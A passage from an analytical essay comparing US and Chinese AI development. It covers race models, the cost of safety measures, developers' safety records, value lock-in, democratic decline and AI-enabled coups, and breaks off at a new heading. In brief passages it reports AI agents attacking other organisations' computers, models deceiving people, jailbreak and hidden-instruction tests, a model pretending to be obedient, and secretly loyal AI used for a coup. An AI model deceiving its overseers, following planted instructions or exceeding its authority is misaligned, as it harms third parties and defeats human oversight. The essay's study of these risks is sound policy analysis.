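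Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capability can make a race more dangerous. In the two-team race at full enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 per cent if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that knows its rival is close behind takes the greatest risks. Public rankings of AI models may therefore do some harm, although they also help governments and customers. The finding does not apply to inspections of a rival's precautions, because the researchers modelled only information about capability.

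### What the model leaves out

In the model, the race ends when one team wins, and only the winner's precautions matter. A real developer that comes second will probably release its AI anyway, perhaps with open weights. A two-year American lead would give people more time to prepare for a careless Chinese release, but wouldn't prevent it.

The model's teams also don't correspond neatly to countries. American developers are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but often only weeks ahead of each other. An American company deciding whether to spend another month on testing may worry far more about losing customers to a company in the same city. The lead that matters for this decision is its lead over its nearest competitor, and slowing China down doesn't increase it.

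Other simplifications affect the result in less obvious ways. Teams in the model always lose a unit of speed for each unit of safety they add, although in reality a careful company may sometimes be faster because it has fewer accidents. The teams also can't make agreements or share what they learn about safety. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model is simple and suggest refinements, such as letting enmity differ between teams.

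The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a later model in which losing control of AI can be worse than losing the race. The model comes from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation. Its outcome depends on the gap between two players, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and how sure the players are that there is anything to win. Both players may prefer to pause, both may race, or each may want to pause but fear that the other won't. In the remaining case, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up.

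The article places Amodei's proposals in this last category, because he wants to slow down while using export controls to stop China catching up. According to the article, the follower in the model stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have that effect. If that's right, showing Chinese officials how AI systems go wrong would be more useful than the Armstrong model implies. But we can't use the model to determine which of the four cases the two countries are in.

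### Whether a large lead buys time for safety

Anthropic wants the United States to lead China by 12 to 24 months, partly because in a close race companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments hesitate to regulate. It also thinks the lead would make safety talks with China more productive, since the United States would have more influence.

In his September essay, Amodei estimated that if developers had another year or two before models reach critical capabilities, and spent it on alignment (making AI systems do what their designers intend), they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have more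 to study.

However, he wants a year or two, and the current lead is about seven months. If democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, as he argues, they could get the rest of that time only by increasing the lead first or by persuading China to slow down too.

A country that leads in AI also won't necessarily use its lead for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment at the crucial moment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that this assumes the US government treats safety as an important goal, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They also doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States built something that could overpower it.

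Events since September give their first objection some support. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and said that a strong and smart president was the only safeguard the country needed. At the end of the month, he and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement asks each company for technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the whole system.

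The accord is voluntary. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt these controls, and that the one thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. The author, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, wouldn't have accepted this wording in any of them.

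Companies can still act alone. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay, published in November, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. But Amodei now wants laws that would require audits and put "speed limits" on AI that builds its own successors. OpenAI also cancelled a model release in September over safety concerns. The Armstrong model does not easily explain that decision, since OpenAI had several close rivals at the time.

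A developer can use extra time well only if it can stop when it needs to. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains this with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's "safety range" is the most capable AI it could handle safely, and its "capability frontier" is the most capable AI it has built. Development is safe while the safety range is ahead of the frontier. Tests can show that the frontier is about to pass the safety range, but this warning is useless if competition prevents the developer from stopping.

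Racing also leaves less time for the research itself. If a developer doubles its pace, researchers have half as much time to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. More capable AI might make up for some of this by helping with the research, but it can't do much to speed up legislation or negotiations between governments.

If Tegmark is right that nobody knows how to control the AI that the entente strategy calls for, a lead only means that the coalition of democracies loses control first. He suggests that each government impose binding safety standards on its own companies and allow only AI that people can control. Neither government would have to trust the other at first, because each would be protecting itself from AI built by its own companies. Once both had standards, they could press other countries to adopt them.

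This proposal works only if both governments believe that losing control of AI is likely. An American president who thinks the danger is a hoax has no selfish reason to hold American companies back. Amodei believes that developers can build powerful AI safely if they take enough time. Whether a lead is useful therefore depends largely on how hard alignment is.

### How much speed safety costs

The argument that competition makes AI less safe assumes that precautions slow developers down enough to matter. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that the cost of precautions is very small. Testing whether a model can hack infrastructure or help make biological weapons might cost a large developer $25 million, about 0.1 per cent of the $25 billion or more that training a future model might cost. After asking people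 at AI companies about staff and delays, he raised his estimate to 1 per cent, and he allowed another 1 per cent for rules that campaigners might ask for next.

Alexander estimated the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one, which safety rules would lower to about 9.8 to one. He equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the rules would shorten the lead by about three to six days. Even if their effect were ten times larger, the lead would shrink by only a month or two. By contrast, selling China enough advanced chips could cut the American advantage in newly added computing power from 30 to one to 1.7 to one, which by the same conversion would shorten the lead by 15 to 30 months.

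This is a strong reply to people who oppose safety tests because of China but are happy to sell it chips. It is a weaker reply to today's arguments about slowing down. Alexander was writing in 2025 about disclosure and testing rules that don't limit how fast a company can do research. Amodei's speed limits would restrict the research itself, so they could cause a delay of far more than a few days.

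*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) concludes that the United States could accept this kind of slowdown without falling behind China. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power for AI. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If so, it could slow to a little over half its top speed and still keep pace with its Chinese rival.

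The estimate depends on computing power staying scarce in China and divided among several companies. If the Chinese government combined the computers of four equal developers, the total would be slightly more computing power than the American company has in Parrack's comparison. Export controls could also fail, or spies could steal the finished model. On theft, Parrack argues that a slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security, and he thinks the lead is unreliable without that improvement anyway.

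Carelessness also slows companies down. Parrack argues that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. The company has notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its AI agents. 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who opposes a coordinated slowdown, thinks giving up some performance for reliability is simply good business. He has also pointed out that a company could face enormous legal claims if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack. These incentives should encourage some caution in any country with demanding customers and working courts, but they are weaker for harms too large for any company to pay for.

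Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries gain little from dropping safety rules, even when doing so speeds them up, because rivals soon copy the advance and the missing safeguards leave everyone exposed. Some of his main evidence is that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. That measure exaggerates how close they are, but a lead of seven months supports much the same argument. A government that gives up a safeguard to gain a few weeks will probably lose that gain long before it restores the safeguard.

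### Why both sides might race anyway

Each country may still feel it has to race because the other might. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The table applies their numbers to the two countries, with the American payoff first. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, not their size.

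| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States should therefore race whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both then race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

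Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these numbers make a race look too attractive. They worry about AI escaping control, but also about someone using it to seize power, a war to stop a rival getting it, a collapse after too many rapid disruptions, and people gradually handing over control because their competitors do. Solving alignment would deal directly with only the first of these dangers. They therefore lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race.

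This doesn't change the decision, because 1 is still better than 0. The decision would change only if a race were worse than letting the other country win. For example, if both countries got −1 from racing, each would do better to hold back once it knew the other was racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but don't rely on it, and say they are unsure whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to do so.

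Their other main argument is that a small lead in AI may gain a country little. Winning would matter most if it gave a country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate all others, and they doubt that being slightly ahead is enough for that. A country might need AI that is 15 steps more advanced than its rival's, in which case being one step ahead would gain it very little. The rival could also steal the model or sabotage the data centre before the gap grew too large.

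If racing alone were worth only 2, each country would want to do whatever the other did. Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better if *p* is more than one-half. That threshold comes from the invented numbers, but in this version the American decision depends on what China is likely to do, which American policy can influence.

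Rendall and colleagues add that a large lead may be dangerous in itself. In the Armstrong model, a follower that falls far behind accepts defeat, but a real government with nuclear weapons has other options, including war. They think neither country is likely to start a war over activity that appears harmless, but that war would be more likely if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself and about to give it a decisive advantage. A large lead could therefore make war more likely even when it makes developers safer.

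### Whether China is racing towards the same goal

The Chinese government talks more about using AI than about building the most powerful system possible. Its "AI+" plan, published by the State Council in August 2025, aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It sets targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It sets no date for AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

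The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) have a similar emphasis. They call for China to lead in industrial applications of AI, and for better laws and ethical rules to govern it. Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting models a year or two behind America's but putting them into factories, robots and drones sooner. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything probably wouldn't choose that strategy.

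Spending is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. China's private investment in AI is far below America's, and state spending, though large, doesn't look like a crash programme to build AGI. But investment also depends on how much money is available and what it can buy. A country that can't get enough advanced chips will have smaller data centres whatever its ambitions.

China's treatment of American chips is better evidence because it involves a choice. In September 2025, the Chinese internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that Nvidia was still facing Chinese pressure to support local chip suppliers that December, although the US government had allowed it to resume selling its H20 chip. A government that believed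 the race would be over in two years would probably take every useful chip it could get. Refusing some makes more sense if it expects to compete for decades and wants its own chip industry.

Washington's behaviour hasn't been consistent with an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues note that it repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 under certain conditions, though it tightened other rules in November 2026. They also see less secrecy on both sides than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-linked sources have produced almost all the claims that China is racing to superintelligence.

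Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has made AGI the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Because Chinese developers publish much of their work and need the state's permission to operate, the government could turn their projects into a national programme quite quickly. It could also be running a secret programme that would not show up in public plans or spending figures.

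The evidence suggests that Beijing was not in an all-out race for superintelligence in 2025. Whether that is still true is less certain, since AI has become much more powerful in 2026 and Chinese officials have noticed. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview to an opponent mounting "a fully automatic Gatling gun" while China was still sharpening swords. In September, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantage to hold others back, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one. Even without such talk, seeing what American models can do might have the same effect.

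### How careful developers are in each country

The best-known comparison of safety is a September 2025 report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tested how models respond to clearly malicious requests combined with a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of these requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material AI agents were working with, such as an email. Agents using the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those using leading American models.

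These differences are very large, but they come from tests of one Chinese developer's 2025 models using particular methods of attack. The tester also belongs to a government that wants American models to sell. More recent evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to DeepSeek. Anthropic, itself a competitor, cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was far less likely than leading American models to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

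For open-weight models, including those from Meta and OpenAI, refusals offer limited protection because users can retrain the model to stop refusing. A careful developer would therefore have to test what a model can do before deciding whether it is too dangerous to publish. Anthropic says that as of 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results for those four kinds of weapon. Some may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders can't check.

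The best American developers also come out ahead in broader ratings, but American companies differ widely. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, graded eight companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety plans and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other two American companies, xAI and Meta, got a D, as did DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), while Alibaba got a D−. On these grades, knowing where xAI and DeepSeek are based would not help a customer much in choosing the safer one.

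The institute acknowledged in an earlier edition that its method may be unfair to Chinese companies. The institute gives credit for voluntary policies and openness, which are less common in Chinese business. Chinese companies also have less need to regulate themselves because the state already regulates them, whereas the US government relies mostly on companies' promises.

But much of China's compulsory testing concerns politics, privacy and other everyday harms. A model could pass all the required tests and still help an expert make a virus more dangerous. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers weapons and loss of human control, but it isn't legally binding. The 2023 rules on generative AI also don't apply to systems that a company uses only in-house, which is a serious gap because a powerful model can do damage during training or testing, before the public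 has access to it.

The United States has similar gaps at the national level, although some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. These rules apply to most of the leading American companies because they do business there. But like the Chinese rules, they do not require developers to get permission before training a more powerful model.

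American developers with good safety practices have still had safety incidents. OpenAI had one of the best safety grades in December 2025, yet its agents attacked other organisations' computers the following summer. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic and across the industry. Chinese developers may have had fewer such incidents because their models were weaker, or they may not have reported them. We therefore can't tell from safety practices which country's AI is more dangerous, since a careful company with a very powerful model may pose a greater risk than a careless one with a model that can't do much harm.

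It is also unclear how much Chinese developers' nationality explains their weaker practices. They have less money and computing power than their American rivals, and a company that is behind has more to gain from cutting corners. In the Armstrong model, the follower has to be less safe than the leader to have a chance of overtaking it. If China moved ahead, its developers might become more careful and American ones less so. The low grades for xAI and Meta fit this explanation, since both have spent much of their time trying to catch up with other American companies.

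### Whether Beijing would stop a dangerous system sooner

Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies China's leaders, has suggested a reason China might be safer. The Communist Party is very protective of its power, so it would quickly stop an AI system that seemed likely to escape its control. An American company might argue for months with regulators, investors and courts about such a system, but a Chinese company would have to obey the Party at once.

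The Chinese Communist Party has stopped powerful companies before, at great expense. In November 2020, regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, that of Ant Group, a payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. Since the party's leaders were willing to do that to a payments company, they would presumably also stop the development of an AI that might replace them.

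However, the leaders would first have to learn of the danger. Officials in China often hide bad news from their superiors, and people who raise the alarm can be punished. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. An engineer who discovered that the AI in an important national project was deceiving its operators might reasonably keep quiet. American employees also have reason to fear for their jobs, but they can go to journalists, courts or members of Congress.

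The party's idea of a dangerous system may also differ from everyone else's. It would probably act quickly against a model that criticised Xi Jinping, but it might trust one that seemed loyal and helped the police find dissidents. If that model was only pretending to be obedient, the party's fear of losing power wouldn't help. It might make things worse, because leaders who fear their own officials have a reason to give more responsibility to a machine that never seems to disobey.

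The American government can act quickly too. In June 2026, its order made Anthropic switch off two models the same day, over a risk much smaller than losing control of AI. Shih's argument is a good reason not to assume that an authoritarian government would be reckless. But to stop a system in time, a government has to notice the danger as well as have the power to act, and secrecy makes danger harder to notice in China.

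### What rivals can still agree on

Both governments would suffer if either lost control of a powerful AI, so they have a reason to help each other avoid it even while they compete. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A better method of alignment could be worth sharing for the same reason. But some methods for making AI more reliable also make it more useful, so sharing them could help a rival catch up.

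Agreements to slow down are much harder. Amodei's September essay proposed several levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The New Indian Express compares the more ambitious levels with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which exempted underground tests because the two sides couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. A data centre training a more powerful AI looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside, or chips would need to report how their owners were using them, and neither government has agreed to either.

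Relations between the United States and China were mixed in the autumn of 2026. China's foreign ministry condemned Amodei's September essay as fearmongering and said all parties should work together on AI. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in the United States, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Within days, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The hotline could stop either country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require them to slow down.

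## Which country's lead would leave a better long-run future

If developers build very powerful AI that works as intended, somebody will have to decide what to use it for. Some writers think this decision could shape the world for centuries. They argue that a country far enough ahead in AI could dominate all the others, and that its rulers could then use AI to keep their values in force indefinitely.

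This argument depends on three conditions. People must be able to control the AI, because if it pursues goals of its own, its developer's nationality will hardly matter. The lead must last long enough for the leading country to turn it into power over other countries. And the state must hold that power. If the head of a company holds it instead, the future depends on what that person wants, and two executives from the same country can want very different things. The state will probably insist on holding it, though, since few governments would leave a private company in sole charge of something that could overpower them.

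### How a lead could become dominance

To dominate all other countries, a country would need a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People who want to race China often assume that AI could provide one, but *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats this as a premise that needs its own defence.

The most obvious route to dominance is military. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles without upsetting the military balance, but not in superintelligence. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, explores a peaceful route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The leader's economy might grow so fast that all the others become small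 by comparison.

Whether a short lead is enough for this depends on the speed of growth. Suppose two economies are the same size and AI makes each double every year, but the second starts doubling seven months later. The leader ends up about 1.5 times as large as the follower. If AI made them double every month, the leader would end up 128 times as large. No economy has grown nearly that fast, but this is why people who expect explosive growth worry about leads that look trivial today.

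The follower could try to catch up by copying. In a reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one critic points out that people would still leak and steal secrets at a human pace even if AI made the leader's research 100 times faster. With research that fast, a seven-month lead would equal about 58 years of ordinary progress. But the follower's spies could use AI too, and stealing one finished model might close most of the gap.

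In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) argues that neither country is likely to get a lead of this kind. He points out that Chinese developers are only months behind, and that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended after four years, though many of the bomb's developers had expected it to last. He also cites growing doubts among researchers about a sudden takeoff, in which AI improves itself faster than people could. Drexel was writing in June 2026, and by September Amodei was reporting that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. A lasting breakaway still seems less likely than a close contest, though Amodei's report makes it harder to dismiss.

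A lead without dominance would do little to spread the leader's values. Drexel's example is the internet. American engineers designed it to resist central control, but the Chinese government turned it into a tool of censorship and surveillance.

### How rulers could lock in their values

Lock-in means that some values or rulers become very hard to change for a very long time. Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, the heirs wanted something different, soldiers refused orders, people revolted or a foreign army invaded. Advanced AI could make all of these less likely. Machines could replace the soldiers and watch people more closely than they are watched today, and a dominant state would have no foreign rival to fear. A dictator could also leave behind AI systems that kept following his instructions after his death. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022)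 that such systems could store exact copies of their goals and correct any errors, and so might pursue the same goals for millions of years.

This is speculative, as some of its supporters admit. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. A ruler would have to write instructions that still made sense in unforeseen circumstances. But lock-in wouldn't need to last millions of years to matter, since two centuries of bad government would be terrible.

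The possibility of lock-in also means that a democracy's lead only delays a permanent dictatorship unless the yearly risk of one keeps falling. If a democracy has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning into a dictatorship that nobody can remove, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 460 years.

### The case for a liberal democracy

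The usual case for preferring an American lead is about political systems, not Chinese culture. Taiwan, which shares much of that culture, is a liberal society with competitive elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) scores countries from 0 to 1 on how liberal and democratic they are, and gives Taiwan 0.70 and China 0.04.

The first difference is personal freedom. The Chinese government has restricted how many children people may have, and during the Covid-19 pandemic it confined tens of millions of people to their homes. Entrenched governments have rarely eased repression, though rulers who knew that nobody could overthrow them might, since much repression exists to prevent revolt. Even then, free speech would be worth much less if it couldn't change anything.

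Some people who care mainly about total welfare think that life under a Communist Party with very advanced AI might be quite good on average, but they still prefer an American lead because they think a one-party state would miss most of the possible improvements. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that we are justified in relying on an opinion only if others are free to attack it. Three centuries ago, most people accepted slavery and the legal subjection of women, practices that shock most people today. People three centuries from now may be just as shocked by something we accept, such as factory farming. A government that made today's opinions permanent would therefore do great harm, however kindly it ruled. The argument works even if there are no moral truths to discover, because people who can argue and experiment are more likely to end up with a society they are happy with.

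Democracies can also replace their rulers peacefully and drop policies that fail. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. China's one-child policy lasted from 1980 to 2015, although the birth rate had fallen below replacement level in the early 1990s. But American democracy took far longer to end slavery and segregation, which mostly harmed people who couldn't vote. This is a serious weakness here, because foreigners, animals and future generations can't vote in American elections either.

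Academic research supports some of these claims. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises a country's output per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, whereas the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of Chinese people. However, this evidence predates advanced AI. Dictators make terrible economic mistakes partly because officials hide bad news from them, and AI might give them better information.

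### China's record and America's

People usually reply to claims about welfare by citing China's record since Mao. In the late 1970s, China was poorer than India and the average country in sub-Saharan Africa. Over the next four decades, nearly 800 million Chinese people escaped extreme poverty. The Communist Party deserves some credit, because economic reform often fails, as Russia's did in the 1990s. But one-party rule doesn't seem to have been essential, since Taiwan and South Korea also grew very fast, first as dictatorships and then as democracies.

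People outside both countries may care more about war. China hasn't fought a major one since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has since fought in Iraq, Afghanistan and, in 2026, Iran. It is hard to know how much of China's restraint comes from principle rather than weakness, and a decisive advantage in AI would remove the weakness. Given how the two states have behaved, a Uyghur and an Iraqi could reasonably disagree about which is more dangerous.

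It is also unclear which country would share the wealth from AI more widely. The United States is very rich and very unequal, and in 2025 it closed its main foreign aid agency. China's government has made "common prosperity" an official goal and has restrained some of its billionaires, but incomes there are very unequal too. In a 2016 comparison of 24 countries by the Charities Aid Foundation, Americans gave 1.44 per cent of GDP to charity, the highest share, and Chinese people gave 0.03 per cent, the lowest. Those figures partly reflect how much people in each country expect the state to do, and they are weak evidence of what a government would do with a sudden, enormous surplus.

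The terms "American values" and "Chinese values" also hide large disagreements within each country. Americans disagree about abortion, foreign aid and the treatment of animals, so the result of an American lead could depend on which party was in power. Even extreme views are found in both countries. Researchers who surveyed about 1,000 people online in several countries found that 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 per cent of Americans consistently endorsed making some people suffer unbearable pain for ever. The Chinese answers are less reliable because more of those respondents failed attention checks, but a randomly chosen dictator from either country would still be very risky.

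The main argument for a democratic lead is that democratic institutions stop any one person's views from becoming permanent. The United States is clearly better than China by that standard, provided its institutions still work when the most advanced AI is built.

### How democratic the United States still is

Three organisations that rate democracies reported a decline in the United States in 2025. The table gives the scores collected in Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*.

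| Rating of the United States | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 90 | 84 | 81 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

V-Dem, the Swedish-based research project whose data Nord and colleagues use, recorded the steepest fall. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores in its records, which go back to 1789, followed a larger one-year drop. The United States now ranks 51st of 179 countries, below Slovakia and just above Greece. V-Dem bases many of its scores on expert judgement, and gives a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score. Some academics dispute such ratings, and the other two organisations recorded much smaller declines. None of the three organisations rates the United States anywhere near as low as China, which scores 9 out of 100 in Freedom House's *Freedom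 in the World 2026* (2026).

The parts of the index that fell matter more here than the total. According to Nord and colleagues, the measure of how well the legislature restrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. The scores for elections hardly changed, but V-Dem notes that experts rate elections only in election years, so the 2025 scores still reflect the 2024 vote.

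There has since been a partial recovery. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks hundreds of colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then rose to 60 by July 2026 (*A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, 2026). In October, the group expected Democratic gains in the midterms to make Congress resist President Trump more forcefully (Bright Line Watch, 2026). The Democrats won in November, so the checks that weakened most may recover.

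The experts' forecasts for 2032 vary widely with the result of the 2028 presidential election. They expect a rating of 72 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican wins without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican wins with it. If powerful AI arrives around 2032, an American lead could give control of it to very different kinds of government, depending on who wins.

### Whether a few people could seize power in either country

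Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) presents the most serious challenge to the idea that a democratic country's lead is safe. Soldiers and officials in established democracies have usually refused to support a coup, but AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. The report considers systems far more capable than those of 2025 and describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use them to seize power.

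One is open loyalty, where a head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. If developers told the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without saying which came first, the robots might carry out an illegal order. A coup wouldn't require replacing the whole army with robots, since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups.

Another is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Years later, the army might buy robots built with those systems, and its inspectors might not detect the loyalty, especially if the company's AI was much better than theirs.

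The third is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack the army's machines or design new weapons. This could work even if the government and army had hardly begun to use AI.

A coup in the leading country would be especially dangerous, because its organisers might inherit a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Anthropic wants democratically elected governments to be responsible for the most advanced AI, but an elected government could still use AI to avoid the next election. A critic replying to *AI-enabled coups* adds that the organisers would have to trust their AI with enormous power, and few people would be left who could stop it if it had goals of its own.

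Forethought recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and share their best capabilities with several independent bodies. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to take over the country. Some of these safeguards conflict with common advice on how to beat China. For example, putting all American AI development into one secret government project might protect it from spies, but it would give a few people exclusive access. Fear of China could also lead the army to deploy robots before anyone has properly checked whom they would obey.

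Which country leads may still matter. Independent courts, a free press and rival companies could carry out many of these safeguards in the United States, while in China a few people already hold so much power that a leader might not need a coup. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has a 60 per cent chance of leading, and that an American lead has a 70 per cent chance of leaving the world free, compared with 10 per cent for a Chinese lead. The overall chance of a free world is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to either the chance of an American lead or the chance that such a lead leaves the world free raises the total to 52 per cent. If the United States were already more than 60 per cent likely to lead, a ten-point gain from safeguards would help more than a ten-point gain in its chance of leading.

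### When racing is worth the risk

Someone who prefers one country's lead still has to decide how much danger to accept to secure it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that rapid development is making developers cut corners and could lead to catastrophic accidents.

A calculation can compare the two risks. Suppose success for country A is worth 1, success for country B is worth *b*, and a disaster is worth 0. Suppose also that racing raises A's chance of leading from 0.6 to 0.8 but lowers the chance of a safe outcome, whoever leads, from 0.9 to 0.7. The expected value is 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4*b*) without racing and 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2*b*) with racing.

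| Value of B's success | A doesn't race | A races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

If B's success is worth half as much as A's, racing is a mistake. If it is worth nothing, racing is slightly better. The two choices are equally good when *b* is about 0.09, so someone can believe that B's success would be only a fifth as good as A's and still oppose racing. (In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that would be an enmity of 0.8.)

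The moral comparison therefore matters a great deal, but mostly at the extremes. Someone who thinks a Chinese-led world would be comfortable but unfree might set *b* at 0.5, while someone who thinks it would miss nearly all the value of a free future might set it close to 0. A negative value means B's success would be worse than a disaster, and some people may see permanent totalitarian rule this way.

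Even when *b* is 0, small changes in the other numbers can make racing not worthwhile. This would happen if racing lowered the chance of a safe outcome to 0.67 instead of 0.7, and nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely. It would also happen if racing led A to concentrate control of its AI among so few people that A's own success was worth 0.95 instead of 1. But if racing hardly affected safety, A should race whenever it considered its own success better than B's.

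The calculation leaves out the possibility that neither country gains a decisive advantage, in which case who leads matters much less. It also leaves out any agreement to slow down, and assumes that B doesn't react. If B races too, A may be left with its original 0.6 chance of leading and the lower level of safety. When B's success is worth nothing, the expected value then falls to 0.42, compared with 0.54 if neither had raced.

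## Who gains from saying that origin matters

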